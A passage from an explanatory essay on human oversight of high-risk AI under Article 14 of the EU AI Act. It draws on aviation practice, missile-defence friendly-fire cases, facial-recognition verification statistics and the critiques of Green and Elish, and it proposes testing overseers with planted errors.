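Two American missile defence systems with similar automation show how much depends on the organisation that runs them. Kahn and colleagues report that the US Army ran its Patriot system in automatic mode by default and trained operators with rote drills. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents, two of which killed a total of three people. In some of the incidents, a person had to approve the engagement and did so although the target had been wrongly identified.

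The US Navy gave more weight to human judgement with its AEGIS system. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. AEGIS had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported it as military and descending. The power to disregard a system, which Article 14 requires, can therefore cause an accident as well as prevent one.

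### Two people for a face match

Article 14(5) adds a rule for remote biometric identification, in which a system identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. These are some of the uses where a false match can do the most harm. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, cites a study of live facial recognition in London, where police judged matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Under Article 26, police who search recorded footage still can't make a decision that harms someone's legal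 position based solely on the system's output, and for a targeted search they usually have to request approval from a judge or other authority within 48 hours.

Pilots talk and divide the work, but Article 14 requires the two checkers to verify a match "separately", which makes them more like two radiologists. Each checker can also veto the match, whereas a monitoring pilot has to challenge a colleague. But the article does not specify whether the second checker may know the first one's answer. Both checkers also start from the same suggested match, so they may make the same mistake.

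An example shows how much this matters. According to Green, Detroit's police chief admitted that the department's facial recognition system was wrong 96 percent of the time. Suppose such a system produces 100 matches, four of them right, and each checker confirms all the right matches and a fifth of the wrong ones. The formula for two pilots who miss the same error then gives these results:

| Who checks | Wrong matches confirmed | Right matches confirmed | Share of confirmed matches that are wrong |
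|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 19.2 | 4 | 83% |
| Two people, ρ = 0.5 | 11.5 | 4 | 74% |
| Two people, unrelated mistakes | 3.8 | 4 | 49% |

A second person checking independently would catch four-fifths of the wrong matches that the first person lets through. But almost half of the confirmed matches would still be wrong, because the system produces so few correct ones.

### The timetable and the missing detail

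Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier delayed them (law firm White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products, according to Leaseurope, a leasing trade body. AI that reads medical scans would probably come under the later date.

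Article 14 does not specify how many errors an overseer must catch or how many cases one person can review in an hour. Technical standards are meant to turn its general requirements into ones companies can test, but delays in writing them were a main reason for the postponement. In July 2026 the Commission still had to issue guidelines on high-risk requirements, risk management and quality management, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

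### What aviation law adds

| | Airline pilots | Overseers of high-risk AI |
|---|---|---|
| Licence | Personal licence and a qualification for the aircraft type | None; the deployer judges competence |
| Recurrent tests | Check every 12 months | Training required, but no repeat test |
| Working hours | Special limits on flying and duty time | No limits in the Act |
| Second person | Two pilots on airliners | Only for remote biometric identification, with exceptions |
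| Incident reports | Compulsory, including for dangerous events that harm no one | Compulsory for serious incidents |
| Investigation | Independent state body | The provider, in cooperation with the authorities |

The Act covers jobs from assessing loans to running a power grid, so a single licence for all of them would make little sense. Deployers could still test their own overseers regularly and after major updates. Kahn and colleagues suggest that organisations and governments may need to set up qualification and requalification schemes suited to each technology. There is also a good case for limiting overseers' workload. Green notes that the people who oversee algorithms may have many cases to review on a tight schedule (the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025)).

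The Act comes closest to aviation law on incident reporting. Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, a provider must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The amendment seems to have left this duty in place, since artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* lists it as applying from 2 August 2026. The Commission was due to issue guidance a year earlier, but in September 2025 it published only a draft (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*).

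Under the AI Act, an incident counts as serious only if it led to harm, such as a death or a breach of fundamental rights. EU aviation law (Regulation 376/2014) also requires pilots to report events that could have endangered an aircraft, normally within 72 hours. The altimeter faults that ended in safe landings before the Turkish Airlines crash would not have counted as serious under the AI Act, although a deployer that recognised such a risk would have to report it. But pilots didn't report most of those faults, so a duty to report near misses doesn't ensure that authorities hear about them.

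### Green's case against relying on overseers

Green's objection would still apply even if the Act had all of aviation's rules. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that most evidence shows people can't do what the policies expect. He was writing about the draft Act, among other policies, but his criticism also applies to the final text. Policies that call for "meaningful" oversight expect people to be able to override the system, understand it and avoid relying on it too much, as does Article 14.

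According to Green, people who can override an algorithm often do so badly. In several US jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. He adds that explanations can backfire and that training reduces over-reliance but does not eliminate it.

Like Bainbridge, Green thinks the task is contradictory, because governments ask staff to catch the mistakes of algorithms that are supposed to predict better than staff do. His example is the Wisconsin Supreme Court, which let judges consider a risk score as long as it did not determine the sentence. If the score never changes a sentence, it is useless, and if it does, the judge has relied on it in the way the court wanted to prevent.

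The promise of oversight can then make a bad tool seem safe enough to adopt. Green adds that even perfect oversight would not resolve objections to a system that is unjust even when it is accurate, such as one used for mass surveillance. Oversight could make such a system harder to oppose. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) questions a similar assumption in US policy.

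### Elish's case: the overseer takes the blame

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that the person closest to an automated system often takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" because they shield the technology from blame, much as a car's crumple zone shields the driver in a crash.

One of her examples is the crash of Air France 447, where American news reports focused more on the pilots' confusion than on the speed probes. She argues that certification encourages this focus on pilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, so when the handover goes wrong, only the pilot appears to have failed. US law also makes the captain directly responsible for operating the aircraft, even though designers and managers have shaped what the captain can do.

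Green describes a similar response to a wrongful arrest in Detroit. The police chief and the companies behind the facial recognition system blamed the police investigation, and the department disciplined two officers. The officers were closest to the mistake, but the chief and the companies had chosen to use the system.

Elish does not claim that this always happens. She writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, not about legal liability. Her counterexample is the Therac-25 radiation machine, whose faulty software gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Its operators could not have known about the fault, and the press blamed the computer. Courts can also hold parties other than the human operator responsible, as the Paris appeal court did when it ruled against Air France and Airbus in 2026.

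The Act partly addresses Elish's concern by placing its duties on the provider and deployer rather than on the individual overseer. A deployer breaks the law if it assigns an overseer without training or the authority to stop the system. But the provider investigates incidents involving its own system, so it has an opportunity and a motive to conclude that the overseer should have noticed the problem.

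### Testing oversight before relying on it

Green wants a government agency to first justify using the algorithm at all, then test whether people can oversee it, rather than simply remove people from these decisions. Developers would run the tests with members of the public in a laboratory, then with the staff who would use the system. The agency would have to publish its case and get democratic approval before adopting the system. It would then monitor the results, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

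None of the policies Green surveyed required such a test of people and algorithm together. Article 14 doesn't prescribe a test either, but its requirement that people can "effectively" oversee a system gives providers a reason to collect this evidence.

The results would probably differ by task. Swedish radiologists found more cancers when they used AI, with almost no increase in false alarms. Green himself cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. These cases suggest that oversight doesn't always fail, but they don't show that it would work for facial recognition or hiring.

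A deployer could measure how often its overseers catch errors by planting some, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands, provided that no one acts on them. If the overseers caught all of 29 planted errors, the deployer could be 95 percent confident that they catch more than 90 percent of errors of that kind, because overseers who catch exactly 90 percent would catch all 29 less than 5 percent of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). To show with the same confidence that they catch more than 99 percent, they would have to catch all of 299 planted errors.

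The planted errors should be about as rare as real ones, since overseers may miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. At one error per 200 cases, a test with 29 errors would take 5,800 cases. The deployer would also have to count the correct outputs that overseers reject.
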